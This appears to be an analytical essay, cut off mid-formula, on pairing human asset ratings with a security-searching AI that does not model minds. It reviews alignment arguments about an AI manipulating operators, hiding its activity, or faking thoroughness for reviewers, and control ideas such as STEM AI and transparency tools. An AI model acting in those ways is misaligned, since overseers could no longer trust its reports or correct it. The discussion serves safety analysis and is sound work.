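# Dividing security prioritization between human asset values and an AI that does not model minds

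## The proposed division of labour and the reasons for it

Security prioritization means deciding which weaknesses in a computer system, a building or a machine to deal with first. Defenders have to choose because they usually find more weaknesses than they have the staff or money to repair. Most established methods consider, among other things, who might attack and what that attacker would want. An alternative design divides the work between people and an AI that does not consider attackers' motives or identities. People state what is worth protecting and how bad its loss would be. The AI then searches software and physical systems for every way to harm those things. It is called a *mind-blind searcher* because it cannot model the beliefs, goals or reactions of people or other AIs. The competing approach is an *attacker-aware system*, a defence that uses knowledge of what real attackers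 do, want or believe. No known study tests the proposed division as a whole, so it has to be judged on evidence about its parts.

In security work, an *asset* is anything its owner values, from a database to a pump to a good reputation. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* of software security defines an *exploit* as an attack that succeeds in compromising a protected asset, though practitioners also use the word for the code or method that does it. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. These points include both loading doors and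 login pages. *Triage*, a word from emergency medicine, means deciding which problems get scarce attention first.

### From stated values to placed defences

The design is a pipeline of four steps. In the first step, managers at a water company, for example, would list its assets and give each an *asset value*, which is the loss if someone steals the asset, alters it or stops it working. They would draw on what they know about the business and about who suffers when it fails. The dosing equipment that adds chemicals to the water would have a very high value, and the customer billing records a lower one.

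In the second step, the AI searches for weaknesses. It receives the list of assets, the program code, the network maps, the plant drawings, and a statement of what an attacker can do, such as reach the public website but not enter the control room. Nobody tells it who might want to poison the water or steal card numbers. It returns *findings*, each of which describes a weakness or chain of weaknesses that leads to an asset and the conditions under which the attack works.

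In the third step, a person or program combines the findings with the asset values to produce a ranked list. The last step turns that list and a budget into defences, such as a software patch, a lock or an alarm, or into a decision to accept the risk.

The bar on modelling minds applies only to the search. Managers and whoever builds the ranking can still think about attackers, so the defence as a whole may still take attackers' minds into account. If the search found every route to harm and the company closed them all, nobody would need to guess what an attacker wants. Companies rarely have the budget for that, so people are tempted to guess when they rank the routes.

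### The safety case for leaving minds out

The reasons for withholding knowledge of people from an AI, even though it is useful to almost any AI, come from safety research concerned with the dangers posed by the AI itself. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set them out in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They use *human model* to mean any representation of human preferences or thinking that a system learns from what people say, do or approve of.

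Kumar and Garrabrant begin with audits. Suppose an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, and people test the AGI on invented city data before they trust it with real data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. If the AGI has no model of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, because the AGI had only its knowledge of transit to work from. If it does model people, a design may appeal to reviewers partly because it fits their tastes. Human modelling raises the mutual information (roughly, how much one thing tells you about another) between the AGI's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. Engineers who reject flawed designs and debug the AGI until they see no more flaws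 are also selecting for designs whose flaws they miss. But this selection acts only between versions of the AGI, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to be weaker.

This argument applies more strongly to some security reports than to others. Someone can test a reported weakness by running the exploit, and the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's tastes. But when a system reports that nothing else is wrong, the reviewer can only judge how thorough the search looks. A system with a good model of reviewers could make its search look thorough without searching thoroughly.

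A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, so Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that this knowledge include little about human preferences. A bug might reverse the sign of an objective, which matters much less if the objective is puzzle-solving than if it is human welfare. The system might also manipulate its operators, hide its activity from them or break into systems they believe secure, all of which are easier with a psychological model of what the operators will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Finally, if a system's objective accurately encodes human values, outsiders can make threats against those values.

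Making a security searcher mind-blind seems to help most against manipulation. It helps much less against the other two hazards, because the pipeline still puts a list of what people most dread losing next to a list of ways to make them lose it. A thief or a reversed sign could turn the two lists into a plan of attack.

The last two arguments rely more on the claim that a good enough model of a person may be something like a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation *mind crime*, and a detailed simulation of a human might share whatever makes humans matter morally. The other concern is unexpected agents. Humans pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may come to contain parts that pursue goals nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think this added risk is small, and do not present the arguments as a whole as decisive.

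All these arguments are about rich models of minds. A system that simulates a burglar's deliberations raises every one of these concerns, but a table of the software flaws criminals used last year raises hardly any, even though it is also knowledge about attackers. The safety case for a search that does not model minds therefore doesn't automatically rule out using such a table to rank what the search finds.

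### Two designs, and what they would cost

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* states the bar on modelling minds more exactly. Arbital was an online reference site with many pages on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In its vocabulary, a *genie* is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Designers of a behaviorist genie would stop it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychologists, who declined to discuss inner mental life. Arbital lists the dangers that the restriction might reduce: mind crime, deception and manipulation of the programmers, recursive self-improvement, and the modelling of distant hostile superintelligences. On this view, an AI that understood only material objects and technology could still achieve very important things. The definition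 allows limited models of minds, so a searcher that assumed only that attackers prefer attacks that need fewer resources might still qualify.

Arbital sketches two ways to build an AI that does not model minds. A self-monitoring genie would detect any modelling problem that threatened to become a problem about minds, and would route it to the approved class. Or designers could use known algorithms, rule out self-improvement and give the system little ability to model humans. The self-monitoring version must reliably notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly affected. This is awkward for a security searcher, because people wrote the code, chose the passwords and laid out the building. The limited version could rely on human monitors to approve each new subject before the system may reason about it. But Arbital concedes that this demands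 a great deal of vigilance, especially if the system proposes a new human-related subject every second.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Arbital's page that he doubted the idea was worth much thought yet. He wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could control until it started thinking about people, and he thought such a failure would point to a deeper problem that would cause trouble anyway. The objection about usefulness is much weaker for a single-purpose tool, because a company that runs a mind-blind searcher can still use other software that knows about people. The objection about control does apply, and it is a reason not to treat mind-blindness as the only safeguard.

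Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how training could impose the same restriction. His "STEM AI" would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers used transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. He thinks the main benefit is that the system would be much less able to trick its overseers. However, he notes that a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create other models that reason about forbidden ones.

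Hubinger's larger doubts were about competitiveness, which he divided in two. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. On training, he left open how well machine learning would do on hard STEM problems compared with fields such as language. Today's leading models learn from human writing, so their skill at mathematics and code is poor evidence of how a system trained without such writing would perform. On performance, he called the confinement to STEM one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, but allowed that work on protein folding or nanotechnology might bring benefits large enough to make up for it. He added a drawback specific to this proposal, which is that a STEM AI cannot help align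 later AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not modelling people.

A defensive search has to meet a lower standard than Hubinger's economy-wide test. It only needs to find attacks about as well as a searcher that does model people, at a price defenders can pay. Whether it can is an empirical question, and the answer may well be different for a flaw in a program's memory handling than for a fraudulent phone call to the help desk.

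### Oversight teaches the system about its overseers

The main argument against this proposal is also about safety. Developers can train an AI on its results alone, or they can also have people judge how it reasons. Results, such as whether an exploit ran or a proof checked, can be fairly independent of human psychology. But nobody has a neat rule for good reasoning that doesn't rely on human judgement, so feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about the people who give it, and a system that learns to satisfy them will learn about them. Keeping the AI ignorant of people therefore means giving up much of the human oversight that might have kept its reasoning sound. Reasoning shaped only by success could turn out strange and hard to follow.

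Defenders of mind-blindness can reply that a complete ban on modelling minds is easier to police. An inspector who looks inside a system may be able to tell thoughts about pipes and code from thoughts about people. Overseeing a system that models humans requires a much finer distinction, between honest and manipulative thoughts about people. The two approaches carry different risks, and it is hard to say in general which are worse. The ban suits exploit search well because a machine can check so many of the results. It also looks safer for moderately capable systems than for extremely capable ones, because a powerful system with goals of its own would have reasons to learn about the people around it and might do so quickly.

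Current research has not settled the question either way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "machine unlearning", which suppresses chosen capabilities in a model, and reports that it can make models safer but sacrifices some good uses. Its examples are knowledge of biological hazards and the editing of nude images, which are far narrower subjects than human minds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for "knowledge-limited" systems, which can neither access *nor infer* information beyond their authorised domain. A claim of mind-blindness would fall into this category. The condition on inference is the harder one to meet, since a searcher that had never read any psychology might still work out from a company's code how its programmers think.

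Another approach keeps the AI's knowledge of minds but tries to remove the motive to misuse it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a design that separates prediction from the pursuit of outcomes. Its training aims to leave the predictor with no incentive to manipulate people toward a result it prefers, and to let it evaluate people's claims and goals without adopting those goals. If that works, a security tool could reason about attackers without the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, and the best reason for using a searcher that does not model minds would largely disappear.

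Kumar and Garrabrant warn that it is hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. Even tasks that seem independent of humans carry some information about the human motives behind them. A transit system is built for human passengers, so its specification describes them a little. A set of abstract puzzles holds traces of its designer. Security rankings can reveal information about people in a similar way, because a score fitted to past attacks reflects the attackers' aims.

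### The factor in dispute

How much such a leak matters depends on what a ranking has to contain. The usual measure of a finding's importance is its expected loss:

**expected loss = chance an attack is tried × chance it works × loss**

The chance that it works assumes that someone has tried, and the loss assumes that the attempt has succeeded. Standard risk methods divide the problem in much the same way. NIST has organisations estimate how likely a hostile event is to begin, then how likely it is to do harm once begun, and set the result against the size of the harm. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, uses the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt becomes a loss, and the magnitude of the loss. (Confusingly, it calls the middle term "vulnerability", which elsewhere means the weakness itself.)

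In the proposed design, people estimate the loss an attack would cause. The AI's search helps estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, but it isn't enough on its own. The Open Group defines this probability as the chance that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls, so someone also has to estimate how capable the attacker is.

The remaining factor is the chance that anyone tries, which both standards tie to the attacker's mind. For hostile threats, NIST bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. The Open Group says that a deliberate act depends on the value and effort the attacker expects, and on the risk of getting caught. A search can reveal something about effort, but not what an attacker wants.

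Ranking findings as if every attack were equally likely to be tried, using only its chance of working and what it would cost, can put them in the wrong order. In an invented example, an attack on the water company's dosing equipment has a 10% chance of working and would cost $100 million, while an attack on its billing records has an 80% chance of working and would cost $2 million. The expected losses per attempt are $10 million and $1.6 million, so dosing ranks first by a factor of 6.25. But if thieves are common and poisoners rare, the chance of an attempt in a given year might be 50% for billing and 1% for dosing. The expected annual losses are then $800,000 for billing and $100,000 for dosing, so billing ranks first.

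The order here depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so doubling both would not change it. Billing ranks above dosing only if attackers are more than 6.25 times as likely to try it. Assuming equal chances therefore does little harm when findings differ enormously in the damage they threaten and attackers spread their attempts fairly evenly, but it does a lot of harm when attackers concentrate on a few targets. The Open Group would still object to this shortcut, arguing that looking only at the worst case means thinking "in terms of possibility rather than probability". A defender of the design can answer that a poor guess about motives may mislead more than no guess.

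For the design, we need to know whether a useful ranking requires an estimate of how likely someone is to try each attack, and how much more a defender would lose by leaving that estimate out.

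## Stating what is worth protecting

Few managers could say offhand how bad it would be to lose a particular pump or database. Organisations therefore use structured methods to work this out, such as NIST's method for ranking systems by their importance to an organisation's goals. Three methods from industrial security are useful models for the first step of the proposed design because each starts with what an organisation could lose. One helps people list the losses, another scores them, and the third links them to specific equipment.

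### Listing the losses

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted a method for preventing accidents into one for preventing attacks, called STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security). They reasoned that safety engineers and security staff both try to prevent losses, and they shifted the analysis from threats to the system structure that lets a threat cause harm.

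The team first agrees on a short list of losses that the organisation cannot accept. For a water utility, these might be customers falling ill from the water or a district having no water. Next, the team lists the system states that could lead to those losses, such as too much chlorine in the outgoing water. It then draws a diagram of what controls what, including the operators, the control software, the pumps and the sensor readings that come back. For each command in the diagram, the team considers four ways it could do harm. The controller might give the command when it shouldn't, such as adding chlorine when the level is already high. It might also fail to give the command when it is needed, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

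Analysts consider deliberate attacks only in the last step, when they work out how each harmful command could come about. A false sensor reading can cause an overdose whether the sensor broke or someone forged the reading, so analysts need no information about attackers in the earlier steps. The method also covers cases where every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Fault trees, older diagrams that trace an accident back to failed components, tend to miss these cases.

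The US Air Force made a modified version of STPA-Sec the standard mission analysis for its new cyber defence teams, according to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, a biography of the method's creator. This is evidence that people can use the method, but not that it prevents more losses. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, the original method fails to consider some problems outside safety, so a utility that relied on it might overlook the theft of customer records. A list of unacceptable losses also doesn't show which of them is worst.

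### Scoring them

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that does produce scores, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). It is intended for organisations that run critical infrastructure such as power grids. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that an attacker already has access to everything, including all the passwords, as well as the necessary knowledge, engineers and tools. The raters then only have to judge the damage, without guessing whether anyone would attack or could get in.

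The team sets a threshold of harm and decides which systems to examine. In one example, it considers only outages in the transmission system that would cost more than $1 million to repair. It then lists damaging events, drawing on past accidents, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and drops any event that nobody could cause through a computer. (The proposed design would have to keep those events, because its AI searches physical systems too.) The team scores each remaining event on criteria that the organisation chooses. Freeman and colleagues use six in their example for electricity companies:

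- the area affected
- the duration of the outage
- "attack breadth", meaning how widely the damage spreads through the company's equipment and how hard that makes recovery
- confidence that the repaired system is sound
- safety
- cost

Each criterion gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, for no, low, medium or high impact. The team multiplies each criterion's points by a weight from 1 to 3, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total.

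Freeman and colleagues work through a real failure at a power plant that was still being commissioned. A power interruption shut down the control system, the oil pumps did not start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. The repairs cost $12 million and the plant lost $30 million in income. With the criteria in the order above, the score is:

**(3 × 1) + (3 × 5) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 38 out of 70, or 54%**

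The team could score this event even though no attacker caused it. That is good evidence that people can rate a loss without thinking about anyone's motives.

However, the percentage doesn't measure the amount of loss. With the same weights, an event that killed several people but did no other harm would score 10 out of 70, or 14%, about a quarter of the turbine's score. Raising the weight on safety to its usual maximum of 3 would lift the fatal event only to 20%. Adding up the criteria lets several moderate harms outweigh one terrible harm. This is tolerable if the team only wants a shortlist to discuss. But the expected-loss formula multiplies the loss by a probability, so a loss of 50 has to be half as bad as a loss of 100, and CCE scores don't have that property.

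CCE is also a precedent for only part of the proposed design. After the scoring, the team takes the attacker's perspective to work out what information, access and equipment an attack would need. Idaho National Laboratory describes CCE as a "think like the adversary" approach. Peterson (2021), a commentator on industrial security, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it was not primarily a way to reduce consequences.

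### From losses to equipment

A mind-blind searcher needs to know which machines matter, and managers usually think in terms of services. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, developed Crown Jewels Analysis to connect the two. A *crown jewel* is a device whose failure, or failure to work as intended, can make the organisation fail at its mission. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describe a map with four layers:

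1. **Mission objectives**, such as supplying safe water.
2. **Operational tasks** that the objectives need, such as monitoring the chlorine level.
3. **System functions** that the tasks need, such as collecting sensor readings.
4. **Assets** that provide the functions, such as a particular controller or server.

Experts from across the organisation judge how badly the loss of each item would affect the item above it. Their scale runs from total mission failure, through significant degradation and partial loss with a workaround, to little or no loss. Analysts then use software to simulate an asset's failure and trace the effects up the map. In one of MITRE's examples, a gateway between the office and plant networks fails. Staff can no longer monitor electricity distribution, which could make it harder to supply power safely.

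A simulation of failures can miss equipment that matters only because it gives access to other equipment. Suppose the managers of another invented water utility rate their losses on a scale where 100 is twice as bad as 50. They give treatment control 100, pumping 80, billing 30 and staff mail 20. The utility also has a remote-access server, which lets engineers log in from home. If it broke, the engineers would drive to the plant, so the managers give it 0. But someone who took over the server could use it to reach treatment control.

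The utility can correct this with a second map, in which an arrow from one machine to another means that whoever controls the first can get at the second. An asset's *derived value* is then the largest loss that someone could cause by starting from it:

**derived value of an asset = the highest stated value among that asset and everything reachable from it**

| Asset | Stated value | Leads to | Derived value |
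|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment control | 100 | – | 100 |
| Pumping | 80 | – | 80 |
| Billing | 30 | – | 30 |
| Staff mail | 20 | – | 20 |
| Remote-access server | 0 | Treatment control | 100 |

A program can work this out even for a very large network. It starts at the asset with the highest stated value, follows the arrows backwards and gives that value to everything it reaches. It then repeats this from the asset with the next highest stated value, skipping anything that already has a value.

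Nothing in this calculation refers to an attacker's mind. The *change-of-attacker test* is a useful way to check this. A number passes if it would stay the same when attackers' aims changed but the defended system did not. The server's derived value passes because it stays at 100 whether the attackers are poisoners or thieves, and changes only if the managers revise their ratings or someone rewires the network.

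Derived value has two limitations. First, it counts only the worst loss. If the server also gave access to pumping, its derived value would still be 100, although the combined loss might be as high as 180. The true figure depends on how much the losses overlap, since a utility that cannot treat its water may not want to pump it either. Second, it ignores how hard each step is. If only one in ten attempts to get from the server to treatment control succeeded, control of the server would be worth 10 points of expected loss, less than control of billing. In a network where nearly every machine can reach treatment control, ignoring that probability would give nearly all of them a value of 100 and make the ranking useless.

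### The owner's loss and the attacker's gain

The figures in the table measure what the utility would lose, which can be very different from what an attacker would gain. The billing system holds customers' names, addresses and bank details. The utility can supply water without them, so its managers rate billing at 30, but a thief could sell the records for a good price and might have no use for treatment control. A defender who knows only the owner's values may therefore spend too little of the budget on protecting billing.

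How far an attacker's ranking of assets differs from the owner's depends on the attacker's purpose. A saboteur wants the owner to suffer, so the two rankings may be much alike. An extortionist's ranking may also be similar, because owners will pay more to recover something they badly need. A thief's ranking differs most, because thieves care about what they can sell or use. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) describes services that are critical to national security as "prime targets" for sabotage, which infers what attackers will target from what the owner values. That inference is reasonable for the saboteurs that CCE is meant to stop, but it would predict thieves' behaviour poorly.

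Some of this gap is a loss the owner hasn't counted. If criminals use the records to empty customers' bank accounts, the customers bear much of the cost. Managers who include that cost will rate the records higher, without having to estimate how much thieves want them. The gap won't close completely, because a thief's profit and a victim's loss are still different amounts, but managers should decide whose losses to count before they write down any numbers.

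### Beliefs about attackers inside the ratings

A rating meant to describe only a loss can still contain a belief about attackers. CCE has examples of this, even though Freeman and colleagues say that its first phase is mainly about impact, not intent. When the team sets its threshold of harm, it combines the organisation's view of what it can withstand with the damage that adversaries would choose to do. The criterion for confidence in the repaired system covers cases in which an organisation cannot use a system again because the risk of another attack is too high. That loss is real, but its size depends partly on whether anyone wants to attack again. The low level of the scale for attack breadth also refers to weaknesses that people are already attacking.

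Fear can affect a rating less visibly. Suppose thieves steal billing records from a neighbouring utility, and the managers raise their own rating for billing from 30 to 60. If nothing about their billing system or its customers has changed, the new rating fails the change-of-attacker test, because it reflects a belief that thieves are now more interested in billing. If the people who rank the findings also decide that an attack on billing is now twice as likely, the expected loss quadruples when it should only have doubled, because both groups have counted the same news.

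The managers might have a good reason to raise the rating, though. The neighbour's experience may have shown that restoring a billing system takes six weeks rather than the two days they had assumed. That information concerns the loss itself, and would be just as relevant if a flood had destroyed the system. The managers therefore need to record their reasons for every score, as Freeman and colleagues recommend, so that a reviewer can tell the two cases apart.

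There seems to be no published study of how consistently people rate assets with CCE or Crown Jewels Analysis. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that team members may score the same event differently. They suggest that the team discuss the outliers and then combine the scores, for example by taking the average or median, but they give no figures for how often or how much raters disagree.

The worked example by Freeman and colleagues shows how much a disagreement could matter. The team gave the turbine failure 5 points for duration. If it had chosen 3, the total would have fallen from 38 to 32, and the score from 54% to 46%. A utility that examined only events above 50% would then have dropped this one because of a single judgement. Freeman and colleagues also show that the score stays at 53% or 54% when the team lacks information and leaves out attack breadth, system integrity or cost. The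 score changes so little because all three criteria had received 3 points, close to the average for the event. Leaving out duration would have reduced it to 42%. They warn that removing criteria makes a score less valid.

Teams may also redefine the criteria or change the weights if the scores come out too similar. This is sensible within one organisation, but it means a score of 54% at one company can't be compared with 54% at another. Some differences between companies are justified, since a cost that a large utility can absorb might be serious for a small one.

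Several changes to the questions can help people rate only the loss. The simplest is to ask them to suppose that the harm has already happened, as CCE does. Another is to leave out the cause and ask what would be lost if treatment control stopped for three days for any reason. Honicon's *Merkblatt BSI Standard 200-2*, a company's leaflet about a German government security standard, includes questions about what happens if an object fails or if someone alters it unnoticed. Its three categories for the answers are limited damage, considerable damage and a threat to the organisation's existence. Definite thresholds also help, because fear is less likely to affect a rating of "more than five days without service" than a rating of "severe".

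Leaving out the cause loses some information. After a burst pipe, engineers can repair the pipe and trust it again. After an intrusion, they may have to check or replace every controller the intruder could have changed. The utility can account for this work by asking separately what it would take to return to a system known to be sound, without asking whether the intruder will return. Theft is harder to rate because the harm depends on what the thief does with the records. Managers can rate each outcome separately, such as publication of the records or fraud against customers, but combining those ratings into one number requires guessing which outcome is likely.

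### What happens when something is missing from the list

An omission can do more damage than an inaccurate rating. If the managers rate billing at 30 when it should be 40, the ranking changes slightly. If they forget the store of chlorine gas because they think of it as supplies, any attack that releases the gas has a stated loss of zero and goes to the bottom of the ranking. An AI that modelled people might guess that its users care about poisonous gas over the neighbourhood, but a mind-blind searcher can't, so the proposed design depends more on a complete list of assets than such an AI would.

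The map of connections can correct some omissions. If the managers forget to list the remote-access server, the calculation still gives it a value of 100 because it leads to treatment control. MITRE (2021) likewise reports that Crown Jewels Analysis confirms the critical assets people already know about and reveals unexpected ones. But this works only for assets that matter because they lead to something on the list. The chlorine store matters in itself, so the map can't show its value unless someone has listed the harm it could cause.

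The map can also be wrong. If the network records don't show the link from the server to treatment control, the server's derived value falls from 100 to 0. Kertzner and colleagues warn that often no single person or department understands everything that depends on an asset, and they recommend interviewing owners, operators, engineers and technicians. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies in Australia, Canada and elsewhere, published guidance on how organisations should build and maintain an understanding of their operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of threats to space systems lists not knowing which assets are most critical as a threat in itself.

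Some omissions are deliberate. CCE teams may exclude systems that the organisation does not control, such as an outside water supply, or that it lacks the time, money or legal right to examine. The German leaflet says that too large a scope wastes resources and too small a scope misses risks. Managers may also leave out their most sensitive assets for fear that someone will steal the list. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to restrict access to such information, but conclude that not collecting it is more dangerous.

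No procedure can prove that a list is complete. Starting from a few broad losses, as in STPA-Sec, makes gaps easier to see, because reviewers can check whether every loss has causes beneath it and whether every important machine connects to a loss. Past accidents can also help fill gaps, since a gas leak shows what a chlorine store can do without anyone having to imagine an attack. The utility could also mark unlisted equipment as "not yet rated" instead of rating it zero. If the searcher found a way to open the valve on the chlorine store, the managers would rate the finding before it entered the ranking.

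## Describing attackers by what they can do or by what they want

Once the managers of a utility have rated their assets, the searcher needs a description of the attacker. Without one, it cannot separate real attacks from imaginary ones, because a person with unlimited time, money and access could harm almost anything. The description can cover only what attackers are able to do, or it can also include which actions take them little money or effort, what they have done before, or what they want. These additions make it easier to decide which attacks to ignore, but they give the searcher more knowledge of minds.

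### Five kinds of attacker knowledge

Security work draws on five kinds of knowledge about attackers. In order of increasing psychological content, they are:

1. **None.** Some proofs about software never mention an attacker. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a machine, and its makers proved that those instructions do what the source code specifies.
2. **A capability bound**, which states an attacker's access, tools, computing power or numbers and leaves out aims. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described an attacker who controls a network but cannot break encryption. The "design basis threat" that protects nuclear plants is a physical counterpart.
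3. **A cost model**, which adds the single assumption that attackers prefer cheap attacks. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, proposed one for criminals who attack computers in bulk.
4. **An attack record**, meaning data on the weaknesses that attackers have in fact exploited. The security company Symantec collected one from more than a million computers. The KEV catalogue of exploited weaknesses and the EPSS forecasts also belong here.
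5. **A motive model**, which describes what attackers value and believe in order to predict their choices. *But Why Does It Work?* analyses the digital currency Bitcoin on the assumption that miners, who run the computers that maintain its ledger, want to maximise their revenue.

The change-of-attacker test separates the items on this list by how much they depend on what attackers want. If poisoners replaced thieves, a capability bound would stay the same. A cost model would barely change, since poisoners and thieves both prefer less work. An attack record would become a poor guide because the thieves' choices produced it, even though it contains no theory of anyone's mind. A searcher that does not model minds can therefore use a capability bound, and perhaps a cost model, without learning what attackers want.

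### An attacker who controls the network

Public-key encryption gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can look up Bob's public key and encrypt a message with it, but only Bob's private key can decrypt that message. This stops a spy who only listens, and Dolev and Yao asked whether it also stops a saboteur who interferes.

Their saboteur can obtain any message that crosses the network, start a conversation with any user, and have any user start one with him. He can also alter messages and pose as somebody else. He can't break the encryption, tamper with the list of public keys or learn another user's private key.

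Suppose Alice sends Bob her name and a message locked with his public key. Bob confirms receipt by unlocking the message, locking it again with the sender's public key and returning it. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob follows the rules, so he locks the message with the saboteur's key and sends it to him. The saboteur can now read it without breaking any encryption.

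Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the locked text, and Dolev and Yao proved that the repaired protocol is secure. They also showed that a version with an extra lock, which looks safer, is insecure. In that version, Alice locks the message, adds her name and locks the whole thing again. The saboteur copies Bob's reply, wraps it in a message of his own and sends it to Alice, who removes her locks and returns the contents in a form he can open. He now has the original message with one lock left on it. He wraps that up and starts a second conversation with Alice, who removes the last lock for him. This flaw is hard to spot by inspection, and Dolev and Yao warned that informal arguments for a protocol's security are prone to such errors.

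Their alternative was to treat each thing the saboteur can do as an operation on a string of symbols. Locking and unlocking with the same person's keys cancel out. A protocol is insecure if some sequence of the saboteur's operations cancels every lock on a message that Alice or Bob has sent. Nobody can try every sequence, because there are infinitely many, but Dolev and Yao found a shortcut for protocols that use only encryption and decryption. Such a protocol is secure exactly when two conditions hold:

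- the opening message has a lock on it that uses the public key of one of the two users
- nobody who composes a reply applies their own private key without also applying their own public key

Bob broke the second condition when he unlocked Alice's message and then locked it only with someone else's key. For protocols that also put names inside the messages, Dolev and Yao gave an algorithm that decides in a reasonable time whether they are secure.

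This is a close precedent for the proposed division of labour. The users specify the harm, which is someone else reading the message, and a procedure looks for every way to cause it. Dolev and Yao wanted to cover the worst case, so they counted attacks regardless of how likely they were. They included a move by the saboteur that works only if Alice contacts Bob again, which may never happen.

### What a proof guarantees

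Cryptographers often replace the assumption of unbreakable encryption with a limit on the attacker's computing time. The usual limit is *polynomial time*, which means the attacker's work may grow as a fixed power of the key length, such as its cube, but not exponentially. A typical proof shows that anyone who broke the protocol within this limit could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible.

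Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, explain what such a proof guarantees when several parties want a joint result without revealing their own data. For instance, five water utilities might want to know their average number of break-ins without disclosing their individual figures. The proof compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a trustworthy person collects the figures and announces the average. The real protocol is secure if every feasible attack on it has a counterpart in the imaginary one, with results that no feasible computation can tell apart. In the imaginary protocol, a dishonest utility can only lie about its own figure and hear the average, so the same is true in the real one, whatever the utility's motive.

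Such a proof removes the disputed factor from the expected-loss formula. If an attack's chance of working is practically zero, its expected loss is practically zero no matter how many people try it.

A proof about software covers only the parts it verifies, and it holds only if its assumptions do. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, lets information flow through its storage only as its security policy permits. Five years later, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, a newly discovered processor flaw called Spectre violated that property. *The HACMS program*, an account of efforts to eliminate exploitable bugs by proof, describes a similar experience with the compiler CompCert. Random tests found bugs in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, but in the verified middle section they found none of the bugs that they had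 found in every other compiler tested.

Proofs about ciphers have the same limitation. The designers of DFC, a candidate in the 1990s for the US encryption standard, proved that it resisted certain forms of attack. *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST's review of the candidates, noted that other researchers had attacked reduced versions of DFC by methods the proof didn't cover. Assumptions about what attackers can compute also go out of date when somebody finds better mathematics. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys that was designed to resist even quantum computers.

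### Attackers who fear exposure or have to pay

Protocols that protect against every feasible attacker can be slow. Aumann and Lindell wrote that very few efficient protocols met this standard, and that the others were secure only if everybody followed the rules. They proposed an intermediate standard for participants who would cheat if they could get away with it, such as companies that a scandal would seriously harm.

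Their protocols have a *deterrence factor*, written ε, between 0 and 1. If someone tries a method of cheating that would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε × *p*. One protocol achieves this by spot checks. A party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other party opens all but one to see whether they are honest. A cheat who corrupts one of three copies escapes if that copy happens to stay closed, which has a chance of one in three. The protocol also splits each piece of input into random shares, and the deterrence factor depends on both numbers:

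**ε = (1 − 1/copies) × (1 − 2^(1 − shares))**

Three copies and three shares give a deterrence factor of ⅔ × ¾, or ½, and ten of each give about 0.9. One of the best protocols then available against arbitrary attackers needed at least 680 of the components that played a similar role to the copies, although researchers conjectured that 160 would be enough. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a protocol that reaches a deterrence factor of ¼ with roughly double the work of a protocol that trusts everyone, provided that most participants are honest.

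Whether ½ is enough depends on the attacker. If a cheat who gets caught gains nothing and pays a penalty, cheating is worthwhile when:

**(1 − ε) × gain > ε × penalty**

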